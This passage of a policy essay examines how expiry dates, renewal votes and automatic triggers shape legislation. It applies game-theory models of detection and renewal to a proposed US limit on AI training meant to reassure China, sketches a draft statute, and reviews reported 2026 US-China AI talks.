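Kysar thinks regular contact is more likely to bring legislators under a lobby's influence than to make the lobby honest. Her best evidence comes from the tax breaks that Congress keeps renewing. One lobbyist said that with such provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". When a staffer asked a member of Congress why the breaks were not permanent, the member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" After nearly thirty years of renewals, President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent, but Senate Republicans asked him to extend and improve it instead.

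These are only anecdotes, and Gersen has a general reason to doubt that renewals bring legislators more money overall. A lobby will pay less for a shorter law. Suppose a law is worth $1 million a year to an industry, which values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's. A permanent law is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or $10 million. A three-year law is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or $2.71 million. If the industry pays that amount now and again for a renewal every three years, forever, its payments are also worth $10 million today.

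Kysar replies that campaign finance law limits how much a donor can give at once, so legislators cannot collect the full price of a permanent law in one go. With a temporary law, they can collect up to the limit before every renewal. Their threat to let a law lapse is also more credible than a threat to repeal one, because a lapse needs no votes.

But her own figures suggest that few donors reach the limit. Political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money, may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. In 2008, committees that gave a senator at least that much supplied on average only about 12 percent of what senators received from all committees, so most of the money came from committees that could legally have given more.

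The nine cases offer little evidence about campaign money, but they support Kysar's wider point that a deadline gives people something to bargain with, as the Section 702 deadline did in 2026.

Kysar and Gersen disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kysar's objection to expiry dates is weaker for emergencies and experiments, the cases where Gersen most favours them. A first law on AI safety could reasonably count as an experiment, but a tax break being renewed for the tenth time could not.

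### What would come back

A legislature may renew a law without learning anything about it, so a theory of learning cannot predict renewal. Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether certain key decision-makers can accept the permanent law that would return at expiry, not on the temporary law itself. In the US federal government, these include the president, the median member of the House majority and the 60th senator, whose vote decides whether a bill can overcome a filibuster.

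A simple example has three legislators choosing an AI rule on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (the strictest rule). The lenient legislator prefers a rule at 2, the moderate one at 5 and the strict one at 8. A proposal passes only if all three support it, and each supports it only if it is closer to his or her ideal than the law that would otherwise apply. A temporary rule at 3 is about to expire.

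Suppose first that expiry would leave no rule at all (0). The lenient legislator is one step from the temporary rule (3) and two steps from 0, so he votes to renew. His colleagues are also closer to 3 than to 0, so the rule survives.

Now suppose that an older rule at 4 would come back when the temporary one expired, much as state AI laws would when a federal preemption ended. The moderate is one step from the older rule but two from the temporary one, so she refuses to renew it, as does the strict legislator. The legislators cannot agree on a compromise either, because the lenient one will accept only a rule below 4 and the moderate only a rule above it. The temporary rule therefore lapses, even though nobody has amended it or changed their mind about it.

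An election can have the same effect. Suppose expiry would leave no rule, and voters have replaced the lenient legislator with one who wants no rule. The new legislator gets exactly what he wants by refusing every proposal. In general, nothing can pass if the law that would return on expiry lies between the ideals of the two most extreme legislators, because any change would move the law away from one of those ideals.

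The consequences of not acting explain several of the cases better than Gersen or Kysar does. Key legislators could tolerate the emergency order that replaced the export act, so Congress left the act expired for 17 years. The companies' allies found it less acceptable for the FAA to regain its power to write passenger safety rules, so Congress kept extending the limit on that power. The EU's legislators moved quickly in 2026, when the alternative was to let duties begin before the technical standards were ready.

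Drafters include savings clauses to prevent disruption when a law lapses. Oh's argument suggests that these clauses also weaken the pressure to renew the law, because they make a lapse easier to tolerate. In the Section 702 dispute, for example, members of Congress could hold out for a better bill without immediately ending the surveillance.

The lapse of section 215 in 2020 fits the model less well, because the earlier votes in both houses suggest that a version acceptable to both existed. The model's single line also leaves out side deals, such as the offer of a digital dollar ban in return for votes on surveillance. Oh discusses vote trading alongside his model, and anyone using the model to forecast a renewal would need to watch for such deals. His basic method is still practical. A forecaster looks at how members voted the first time, checks which key members have changed, and predicts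 how newcomers will vote from the records of similar colleagues.

### Winning votes with an expiry date

Sponsors often add an expiry date to win over doubters, who know they will get another chance to stop the law. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether this works on the public. In autumn 2019 they showed 1,639 American adults a proposed law about either drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

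The researchers wrote liberal, conservative and neutral versions of each law. Some had no expiry date, some had an ordinary one, and some would expire or continue depending on an evaluation. They randomly assigned readers to the resulting 18 versions, with an average of about 90 readers per version.

The expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, to believe that the sponsors meant well, and to trust a later Congress to change a law that failed. Conservatives thought slightly better of the sponsors of liberal laws with expiry dates, but were no more willing to support those laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromises. If legislators react the same way, frequent use of sunset clauses would gradually make the law more conservative.

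That may not follow, because legislators can bargain over a bill and the people in the experiment could not. In 1994 an expiry date helped to win over opponents of gun control, so the expiry date can itself be the concession. The paper also considers whether the politics of 2019 or the choice of topics affected the result. Liberals may have cared more about reducing overdoses and improving the health of Medicaid patients.

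Evidence from actual bills is a little more favourable. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis on the economics of expiring laws, argues that these laws meet less opposition because they are shorter-lived, and that they can also change social norms so that more people comply. Its study of 1,025 bills from one Congress finds qualified support. But sponsors decide which bills get an expiry date, so those bills may have had better or worse prospects from the start. Random assignment removes that problem, but it involves asking people who have no vote in Congress. Both findings could be true if an expiry date matters to legislators in a negotiation but doesn't change most voters' views.

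### Sixty years of state sunset laws

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt looked for a much larger effect in a 2025 study of American states. From 1976, many states passed general sunset laws covering their agencies. The two economists used about 60 years of data to compare states that adopted such laws with other states. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, adoption was associated with about 27 percent (roughly $9,000) more output per person within ten years. The gains tapered off after about five years.

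A gain of 27 percent over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which periodic reviews of state agencies seem unlikely to produce. According to the summary, some groups of states had small or negative results, and the average effect became "meaningfully smaller" when the researchers excluded states without a good match for comparison. Something else that helped a few early adopters, such as an energy boom, might explain much of the remaining effect.

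The figure is also hard to reconcile with earlier scholarship. Judge Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, thought that state sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, and *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* says that legislatures rubber-stamped most renewals. Quandt's explanation is that the first round of reviews cleared a backlog of useless programmes, after which agencies learned how to survive. That could explain why any benefit faded, but not why it was so large.

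The PATRIOT Act renewals followed a similar pattern. Quandt recommends making the threat of expiry real, requiring a vote for every renewal and investing in better measurement of results. These suggestions are reasonable whatever the size of the effect. But the study concerns whole systems of agency review, and growth in state output is weak evidence of whether an expiry date would improve a single law on weapons or AI.

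### Laws that adjust themselves

In her 2019 article, Kysar fits triggers into a wider theory, distinguishing laws that prompt Congress to act, for instance by threatening to expire, from "dynamic legislation", which changes automatically according to outside criteria Congress set in advance. Her examples include the inflation-linked tax brackets and certain unemployment benefits that depend on a state's unemployment level. In 2017 some legislators proposed that a bill's tax cuts shrink automatically if the economy grew too little, which would have held Congress to its own forecast.

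The triggers in the table are dynamic legislation in this sense. Kysar argues that such laws use officials' expertise without leaving the whole decision to them, and give lobbyists fewer chances to influence the law than repeated votes do.

The anti-satellite ban supports her argument about lobbying, because the administration disliked the ban but could not end it early by arguing against it. The nuclear test ban was weaker than her fiscal policy examples because its trigger could operate only once. An unemployment benefit can grow when jobs are scarce and shrink again when they return.

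Most triggers for weapons and AI are also easier for interested parties to influence than the inflation trigger for tax brackets. Nobody sets the inflation rate in order to move a tax bracket, but a foreign government can decide whether to carry out a weapons test, and an AI company can keep a training run just below a compute threshold. A company that judges its own models against a capability threshold has even more control over the result. Kysar's argument that triggers resist lobbying is therefore weaker when the people the law restrains, or their rivals, can influence the measurement. They may no longer need to lobby for a vote if they can change the number or dispute how an official reads it.

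Kysar also objects that expiry dates disrupt planning. With the EU AI Act, however, the proposed automatic condition threatened to disrupt planning, and legislators chose fixed dates instead.

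## How an AI restraint law could convince a rival and still adapt

An American limit on AI training will help persuade Chinese officials to hold back their own AI companies only if those officials expect the limit to last. But Congress also needs to be able to correct the limit, or suspend it if China races ahead. Economists and political scientists who have studied similar problems in central banking and trade often recommend allowing an exit but attaching a penalty to it.

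### Exits with a price

In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann analysed a government that wants low inflation but is constantly tempted to let prices rise. It can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do. Average inflation then falls, but the banker does too little in a severe slump. In Lohmann's design, the government can dismiss the banker but suffers a loss if it does. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the loss, so the strict policy stands. In an extreme slump the government would accept that loss, so the banker gives way to keep the job. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) examines the same trade-off for a country open to trade.

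A statute could likewise let the President suspend an AI limit in an emergency, as long as it made doing so burdensome, for example by requiring him to publish the evidence and win a vote in Congress within months. The four findings Reagan made on anti-satellite tests in 1985 were almost no burden to him.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) applies a similar idea to tariffs. Leaders who promise low tariffs can't know how hard their industries will later press for protection. An escape clause lets a country break the rule for a while, accept a penalty and then comply again. If the penalty is too low, countries use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure abandons the whole agreement. Under the main escape clause in world trade rules, a country that raises a barrier compensates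 the exporting country or faces equal retaliation.

An AI law could copy the return to compliance more easily than the penalty. A country that raises one tariff can lower another to compensate its trading partner, but a government that suspends a limit on AI training has no equally convenient way to compensate its rival. Selling that rival more advanced chips, for example, would help it in the AI race.

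Rosendorff and Milner think expiry dates and planned renegotiation are less efficient ways to keep an agreement flexible. Barbara Koremenos, who studies agreements of limited duration, considers them more useful. When governments cannot tell which of them will gain more from a bargain, a limited first term lets them sign without permanently accepting a bad division of the gains. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had a first term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. For a statute, this suggests a first term long enough for both countries to learn how the bargain works.

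Marina Halac and Pierre Yared consider an official who knows more than the legislature but wants more freedom than it wants to give. If checking his claims is cheap enough, the best rule lets him act freely up to a limit and exceed it only after someone verifies his reasons. An AI statute could let officials make small adjustments on their own authority but require proof for a suspension. However, proof of what a foreign laboratory has trained is expensive and sometimes unobtainable.

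None of these designs can rely on a court to make a great power keep its word. For the same reason, Bagwell and Staiger's *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2005) studies self-enforcing trade agreements, which each government keeps because it expects to do better that way. A simple game shows when AI restraint would be self-enforcing.

### A game with an expiring law

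In each round, the United States and its rival each either restrain their AI companies or race. The table gives the rival's payoffs, and the American payoffs mirror them.

| | United States restrains | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Rival races | 4 | 1 |

If there were only one round, the rival would race regardless of what it expected the United States to do. With more rounds to come, it may hold back if it cares enough about them. Let *d* be the weight it gives the next round compared with this one. An American law imposes the restraint, and Congress renews it after each round with probability *r*. If the rival cheats, the United States finds out with probability *q*. If the law lapses or the United States detects cheating, both countries race in every later round.

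The constant *r* has a precedent in economics. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) describes a central bank that breaks its promises with a fixed probability that the public knows.

The calculation is simplest if it counts only what the rival gets above the 1 a round that permanent racing gives it. Measured this way, mutual restraint gives the rival 2 a round and racing alone gives it 3. A rival that always complies gets 2 now, and the bargain continues into the next round with probability *r*. Its total is R = 2 + *dr*R, so R = 2/(1 − *dr*).

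If the rival always cheats, it gets 3 now, but the bargain continues only if Congress renews the law and nobody detects the cheating. Its total is C = 3/(1 − *dr*(1 − *q*)). Restraint pays if R is at least as large as C:

2(1 − *dr* + *drq*) ≥ 3(1 − *dr*), and so *q* ≥ (1 − *dr*)/(2*dr*).

A rival that plans to cheat just once faces the same condition. With *d* at 0.9, the rival needs to expect at least these chances of detection:

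| Chance of renewal each round (*r*) | Detection needed (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Below 0.37 | No detection rate is enough |

A law that will almost certainly last can tolerate poor monitoring, because a rival that cheats risks losing many years of mutual restraint. If the law is likely to end soon anyway, the rival has little to lose by cheating. The 1980s anti-satellite ban reached three expiry dates, and Congress renewed it at two of them. Three votes are far too few for a proper estimate, but if the chance of renewal, *r*, were two-thirds, the law would require a detection rate of one in three. The chance of detecting a Soviet test in orbit was much higher than that, but the chance of detecting a secret training run may not be.

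Longer terms greatly reduce the detection rate needed to deter the rival. If Congress votes every round and is as likely to let the law lapse as to renew it, the required rate is 0.61. If it votes only every fifth round, with the same odds, a rate of 0.19 is enough even in the last round before a vote, when the rival's temptation is greatest.

The model leaves out several things that would matter to a real government, most importantly false alarms. If *f* is the chance that the United States wrongly accuses a rival that has complied, the condition becomes *q* ≥ (1 − *dr*)/(2*dr*) + 1.5*f*. Each percentage point of false alarms therefore raises the required detection rate by 1.5 points. False alarms shorten the bargain and reduce the rival's gain from complying, since it may be punished anyway. With *r* at 0.9, a false alarm rate of 10% raises the required detection rate from 0.12 to 0.27.

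The payoffs also stay the same in every round, whereas an AI lead might grow or become permanent. If the payoff for racing alone were 6 instead of 4, the rival would need to expect a detection rate of at least 0.35 when *r* is 0.9, and no rate would be high enough when *r* is 0.5. Someone who thinks one secret training run could decide the contest should therefore have little confidence in any law of this kind.

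The model assumes that the rival learns of a lapse before it has to choose again, so the payoff of 0 never enters its calculation. Real governments may fear that outcome most. They would also have to guess *r* from American politics and *q* from what they know of American intelligence.

### A draft statute

The invented licensing rule could be rewritten to reflect these results. This version assumes that the rule becomes law on 1 January 2027 and that China is the rival.

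| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Core | "No company may train a model above the limit in the annex without a licence." |
| Annex | "The limit is 10^27 operations. The agency may lower it, or raise it to no more than 10^28." |
| Term and review | "This act expires on 1 January 2037. Independent reviewers report every two years from 2029. Congress votes on renewal by 1 January 2035." |
| Trigger | "A breach occurs when a company based in or controlled from China trains a model above the limit without an equivalent licence." |
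| Certification | "Five of the panel's seven members must certify a breach and publish their reasons." |
| Response | "After a first breach, the limit rises to the size of the rival's run. After a second, the agency suspends it." |
| Waiting period | "No response takes effect until 90 days after certification." |
| Restoration | "A suspended limit returns after three years if the panel certifies that China has complied throughout the last of them." |

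The annex follows the division that worked fairly well in Australia's cloning laws. A foreign government would worry that officials could leave the core unchanged but make it ineffective by raising the limit so high that no training run would reach it. The ceiling of 10^28 on the limit prevents that. But if ordinary training runs soon exceed the ceiling, companies with harmless models will need licences too, and they will lobby against the whole act.

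With a ten-year term, Congress votes less often on whether to keep the law, and the reviews let it learn without putting the law at risk each time. A later Congress could still repeal the act sooner, but that would be much harder than letting it lapse. If Congress rejects renewal in the early vote in 2035, the rival will know that the restraint ends in two years. In the model, it then has no reason to comply in the final round, or in the round before that, so the bargain could collapse at once. Without an early vote, though, the rival would spend those two years not knowing whether Congress would renew the restraint.

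### Naming the rival and the act

If the law names China as the country whose conduct would lift the limits, a third country can't end them by accident, as India's tests ended the nuclear test ban in 1998. But naming China also accuses it in a law meant to reassure it, and leaves out a dangerous run by a company in a third country. Congress could list the countries in the annex and require a vote to add another, so that an obscure laboratory's conduct would not release American companies from the limits.

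The act itself is harder to define. A Chinese company can train a model on computers in another country, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese organisations rent capacity in overseas data centres. The wording in the table covers such training runs because it depends on who controls the company, not where the computers are, but someone still has to find them. Prospect's *Jensen Huang* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that up to a third of China's AI computing power may depend on smuggled American chips. If American officials cannot track chips made by American companies, they may struggle to say how China is using them.

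An independent panel would decide whether a breach has occurred, a job that the nuclear test ban did not assign to anyone. Its members would need fixed terms and access to secret intelligence, and they should hear China's explanation before voting. Requiring five votes out of seven would make false alarms rarer, but the panel would also miss more real breaches. If the higher requirement cut false alarms from 10 percent to 2 percent and detection from 50 percent to 40 percent, the result would be slightly better in the model, because the 8-point fall in false alarms counts for 12 points and the 10-point fall in detection counts for 10.

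Presidents would object to a panel that could constrain them on national security. If the panel failed to certify a breach that the President thought obvious, he might ignore the law or seek its repeal. A deliberately difficult override, like Lohmann's, could help. The President could suspend the limit for six months without the panel's approval, but the limit would then return automatically unless both houses voted to extend the suspension. But China would reasonably suspect that a Congress friendly to the President would always vote to extend it.

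### Responding without ending the bargain

Raising the limit to the size of the rival's run gives American companies the same freedom as the rival and no more. A small breach then does not end the agreement, and the United States has a response it might actually use. But a rival could exceed the limit slightly, wait for the Americans to match it, and then do so again, until both countries were training models the law was meant to prevent. Suspending the limit after a second breach discourages this, although it makes any dispute over that breach much more serious.

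The 90-day wait gives China time to stop, explain or show that the panel was wrong, but a cheating rival would use it to extend its lead. In the game, delaying the American response by a full round raises the detection rate needed from 0.12 to 0.16 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 0.5, no detection rate is high enough, because the law is too likely to end before the response arrives. A 90-day wait does less damage if a round is about a year, but the result is a reason to include a long wait only in a law that is likely to last.

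Neither the nuclear test ban nor the sanctions on India and Pakistan provided a way back. Restoration makes a false alarm less costly and gives a rival that has cheated some reason to stop. It also makes cheating cheaper. Rosendorff and Milner cite work by George Downs and David Rocke showing that shorter punishments can support cooperation, but less of it. With *d* and *r* both at 0.9 and no false alarms, the detection rate needed depends on how long both countries race before the limit returns:

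| Racing after detection | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.62 |
| Three rounds | 0.25 |
| Five rounds | 0.18 |
| For good | 0.12 |

These figures assume that Congress must still renew the law in every round of the suspension. They also assume that a return to restraint undoes the breach, which is doubtful for AI. A government can stop testing a weapon, but a company that has trained a forbidden model still has it. China could finish one very large training run, comply for the required time and keep the benefit. The panel might therefore have to insist that the Chinese company lock the model away, and confirming that would require access to Chinese laboratories. American companies would also still have any larger models they had built during the suspension, and they would probably ask Congress not to let the limit return.

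### Published proposals

Legal scholars and AI companies have proposed several laws that depend on future events. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany recommends that legislators decide now how to respond to different ways AI might develop. For example, extra unemployment benefits would begin automatically if AI destroys many jobs, and other measures would begin if it creates jobs. He also proposes safety duties that grow stricter as models become more powerful, and possibly a ban on certain models after a set point. Companies could know in advance which rules would apply to them.

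Skladany counts it as an advantage that legislators could always change these rules. That may be tolerable for a domestic company, but a foreign government would want to know how easily legislators could change them. His examples also mostly concern AI's effects and models' abilities rather than a rival's conduct.

In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten described a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", the best-known treaty proposal of this kind. It would require strict oversight of training above a compute threshold, including audits of models and of companies' security. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. Because a pause would depend on danger rather than on a rival's cheating, one country's breach would not automatically release the others. That makes the treaty more durable than one with a trigger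 tied to a rival's conduct, if all the main powers join and accept the institutes' judgement. It is less reassuring to a government that expects a rival to cheat, and a government whose own company was about to take the lead would have the strongest reason to dispute an order to pause.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that many safety advocates had so far concentrated on measures that would keep options open or prepare for a fast reaction later. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further. He wants a law that bars companies for 60 to 90 days from using a new frontier model to improve its successors, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Regulators could extend the period, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait would slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research and leave time for safety tests.

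This modest restraint is easy to revise because it uses an adjustable number. A foreign government would find it hard to check, because the forbidden work happens inside a company and needn't produce an unusually large training run. Amodei published the essay weeks before the new Democratic Congress was due to sit. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a law but might face a cool response from the White House.

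### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from groups outside either government's control. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides also committed to a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both commitments and said the next round of talks would be in November.

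China and the United States gave different accounts of when their AI dialogue began. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first session had already taken place during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The American administration called the November session the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

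The incident channel could carry the warnings and explanations that the draft statute needs before a panel votes. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say in its announcement when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each country would disclose. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

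On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a useful start to an annex that both governments could accept. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

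After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without an agreed text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement, so the agreement could not serve as the condition for an automatic trigger.

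The follow-up talks are also uncertain. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next session for 27 November. In December, the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, still called the status of the dialogue and the incident channel unclear. Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the talks, had apparently not held a separate meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

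### How American promises look from China

Beijing's public statements about the dialogue are friendly and general. Its foreign ministry calls the talks an "important pathway" and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Senior Chinese AI figures are less willing to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected the American executives' calls, saying "Development is paramount," but he accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute on AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

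Neither man spoke for the government, and rejecting a slowdown is different from doubting that Americans would keep to one. But Gong's remark suggests how an American restraint law might look if its main supporters were companies already in the lead. A related obstacle, according to former American official Chris McGuire, is that China trails the United States but is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the game, a government in that position may value racing at more than 4.

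To make the incident channel work, Gong also suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. A restraint law would need similar definitions, and the two governments could test them on accidents before relying on them to accuse each other of cheating.

Recent American policy on trade and chips gives Chinese officials little reason to expect consistency. In November, days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened controls on access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing blamed divisions within the administration, and that Bessent's own department had helped draft the measures. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. Analysts told CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and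 changing politics in Washington would test the US-China truce.

That truce is extended for short periods at a time. It was due to end on 10 November, but the September summit extended it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A two-month extension may suit tariffs, which a government can change quickly, but it is too short for a company deciding whether to build a data centre for its next model.

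Beijing has responded by relying on Trump. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called him "Xi's best option" for stopping further controls. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office, so Chinese planners know roughly when a promise that depends on him will lose its value. A statute could last longer, but it would need his signature unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto, and he says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.
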